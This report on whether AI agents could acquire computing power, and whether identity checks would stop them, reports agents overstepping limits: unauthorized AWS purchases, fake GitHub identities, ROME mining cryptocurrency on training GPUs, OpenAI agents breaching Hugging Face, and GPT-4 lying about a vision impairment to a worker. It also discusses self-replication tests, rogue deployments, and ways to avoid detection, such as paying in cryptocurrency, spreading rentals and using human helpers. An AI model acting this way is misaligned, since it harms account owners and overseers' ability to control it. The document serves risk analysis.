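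OpenAI's next major model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorized transactions in the company's own simulations of browsing and office work, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It also received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable. These tests measure how often a model oversteps its instructions, not how much money it could raise if it tried.

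### Renting a server

Agents have rented servers in real use, sometimes far more than they needed. In May 2026, an agent with access to its operator's account at AWS, Amazon's cloud, rented five large servers to scan a hobbyists' network, according to Cross's *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (2026). The bill was $6,531 after 24 hours, although a server for $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The operator asked for donations to cover the cost, and Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. The original bill would have been enough to rent eight H100s for more than 12 days.

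Smith's *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (2026) describes a similar case. Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested.

An identity check would hardly have helped in either case, because the agent acted for a real customer. Amazon would have checked the customer and approved the purchase. A spending limit or a request for confirmation would have been more useful. Both agents also had a human operator who could close the account, so although the cases show that agents can make purchases, they don't show that agents can do so without a person's account.

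Some sellers want AI agents themselves as customers. The GPU marketplace io.net launched Agent Cloud on March 25, 2026. BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* describes how an agent can use it to find GPUs, rent them, pay in USDC and shut them down without a login or an identity check. BlockEden.xyz sells infrastructure to blockchain developers, so it has an interest in such services succeeding.

BlockEden.xyz puts io.net's compute leases at more than $20 million in early 2026. If that covers the first three months, it would pay for about 3,300 H100s running continuously at the yardstick price, which fits the 2,000 to 7,000 devices active on a typical day. But the $20 million covers all of io.net's customers, most of whom may be people and companies, and BlockEden.xyz gives no figure for rentals by agents. Its figures may also be unreliable, since it puts Akash's GPU utilization above 80%,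 whereas Messari's data imply about 25%.

According to BlockEden.xyz, H100s on Akash are advertised at $1.20 to $1.80 an hour. At those prices, an AI system supporting itself would pay about $7,000 to $10,500 a month for eight GPUs instead of $16,000. However, the lowest price only helps if someone has eight linked GPUs available at that price.

Agents can also open accounts that require no proof of identity. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports on cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in July 2026. AISI documented 19 actions aimed at real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These included creating fake identities on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had registered accounts with outside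 internet service companies without permission during these tests. Many websites of this kind ask for little more than an email address, so the sign-ups don't show that either model could pass a check requiring a passport and a live selfie.

### Tests of self-replication

A rented server is useful to an AI system only if the system can install a model there and keep it running. In 2024, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, analyzed how AI agents might spread over rented computers without human control and found no decisive barrier to this. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills involved. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of them. But the models struggled to pass identity checks, which is direct evidence that such checks could stop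 AI systems in early 2025.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The evaluations fall into four groups: obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining compute, copying the model onto it, and keeping it there. The top models did best at the early steps, including obtaining compute and money, and struggled with the later ones.

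To replicate, an AI system would have to complete these four steps in sequence. If it had a 60% chance at each step and only one attempt, it would succeed 13% of the time (0.6⁴). It could raise its chances by trying again, but each failed attempt might alert somebody. AISI used simplified versions of the real tasks and concluded that 2025 models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment" inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, where they wouldn't need to rent computing power. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how they monitored the models. METR concluded that the agents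 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

Agents that run on their developer's own machines don't buy computing power, so a rule about cloud customers doesn't apply to them. METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months. Its assessment depended on the companies' cooperation. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information.

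All these results predate the strongest current models. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it had the right tools and access. A model with that ability may be able to take over machines instead of renting them. The RepliBench scores from 2025 are therefore best read as a lower bound on what models can do now, and METR's conclusion may already be out of date.

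### Compute that agents took without paying

The clearest report of an agent diverting computing power is *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. It describes the training of ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar work. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of which looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. It then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

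The records showed that the agent had used some of the training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. It had also connected to a computer outside Alibaba's network. Neither action was part of its task, and no prompt mentioned mining. The team interpreted the behavior as a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the case as an agent going rogue, and cryptocurrency as a way for agents to enter the economy. The evidence for the mining is stronger than the evidence for any plan behind it. Some outsiders suspected that a person had directed the agent, and the timing of the alerts alone can't rule that out.

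Mining would be a poor way to pay for rented GPUs, because if mining earned more than the rent, people would rent GPUs to mine until the profit disappeared. Mining makes sense for an agent only on machines that someone else pays for, such as ROME's training servers.

In another case, a model looked for compute rather than using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then replayed these situations with new safeguards. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that the remaining failures were of low severity, and that in one of them the model explored other compute resources without a clear reason.

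OpenAI agents also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they accessed other outside systems, including the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, but staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. As in thefts of cloud accounts by human criminals, the legitimate customer may have passed every identity check.

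Published incidents can't show how common such behavior is, partly because incidents that nobody noticed don't get published. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may mainly reflect how much each company publishes.

### Whether identity checks are the main obstacle

One view is that identity checks do little to stop AI systems, because they can use channels that don't require them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that an agent without a legal identity would struggle to use a bank, but could pay for cloud servers and access to a model in cryptocurrency. It describes one loop in which the agent earns money and spends it on its own running costs, and another in which it buys more compute and starts copies of itself, so that the group can survive if somebody shuts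 down one member.

The quantities support this view for a single server. A $16,000 payment is about one 60-millionth of the USDT and USDC that people move between self-custodied wallets on Ethereum in a year, and eight GPUs are about 0.03% of the roughly 27,000 that decentralized networks may have had in use. Even if one cloud company checks its customers thoroughly, an AI system can still rent elsewhere.

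The table shows what larger numbers of servers would require at the yardstick price.

| Servers with eight GPUs | GPUs | Rent per month | GPUs needed, compared with the 27,000 on decentralized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $16,000 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 800 | $1.6 million | 3% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | $16 million | 30% |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | $160 million | About three times the total |

Skeptics of the first view reply that an AI system would run out of money before identity checks mattered. The yardstick server costs $192,000 a year, and paying anonymously doesn't help the system earn that money. Lack of money is probably the tightest limit on a system that starts small and earns its income honestly. It is a much weaker limit on a system that steals or needs less hardware. A single H100 costs $2,000 a month. An agent that buys access to someone else's model may need only a small server for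 $5 to $10 a month plus the cost of its requests, although the model's provider can cut it off.

As an AI system rents more servers, the supply of hardware becomes the limit. To rent 1,000 servers, it would need nearly a third of the networks' GPUs, and prices would rise long before it got them all. To rent 10,000, it would have to turn to ordinary cloud companies, more of which check their customers' identities. Even then, it would have less than 5% of the computing power OpenAI was using in December 2025. But each server can run many conversations at once, so even 1,000 could support tens of thousands of agents.

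Someone may also detect the agent first. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two technologies, argues that a wallet lets an agent make payments automatically but doesn't make it autonomous, because administrators can shut down the servers it runs on. But a server's owner needs a reason to do that. ROME's mining set off a firewall, and the AWS agent ran up a startling bill. In both cases, the machines' users were paying for something they hadn't asked for. A GPU owner whose customer pays the rent on time has much less reason to check what that customer is doing.

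A large rental may still attract attention on a marketplace as small as Akash. If an AI system spread its rentals over several providers and months, each would look less unusual. A provider that noticed a large customer also couldn't tell from that alone whether it was an AI system, a startup or a university.

The remaining objection is that a person would supply the identity anyway. The trade in resold access to AI models already includes accounts that people verified with their own faces and documents. The person may not know that they are helping an AI system. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked if it was a robot. An AI system with some money could presumably pay somebody to open a cloud account.

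A full identity check on a registered company covers its beneficial owners, so an AI system that used a company would still need somebody to act as a beneficial owner on paper.

The law could also put the duty on whoever provides the agent's wallet. *SoK* describes a reading under which the infrastructure operator, not each agent, is the virtual asset service provider (VASP) and must identify the customers behind all the agents on its platform. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* would also require evidence linking each action to a user's instruction or a company's policy. Both ideas work for agents that use a company's wallet service, but an agent that generates its own key has no wallet provider.

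An identity check that forces an AI system to find a human helper is still useful, because the helper can refuse, demand more money or report the request, and police can question them afterwards. A 10% fee would add only $1,600 to a server's monthly cost, so the price alone is a small obstacle. But a system that rents 1,000 servers from many companies might need dozens of helpers, and any one of them could expose it.
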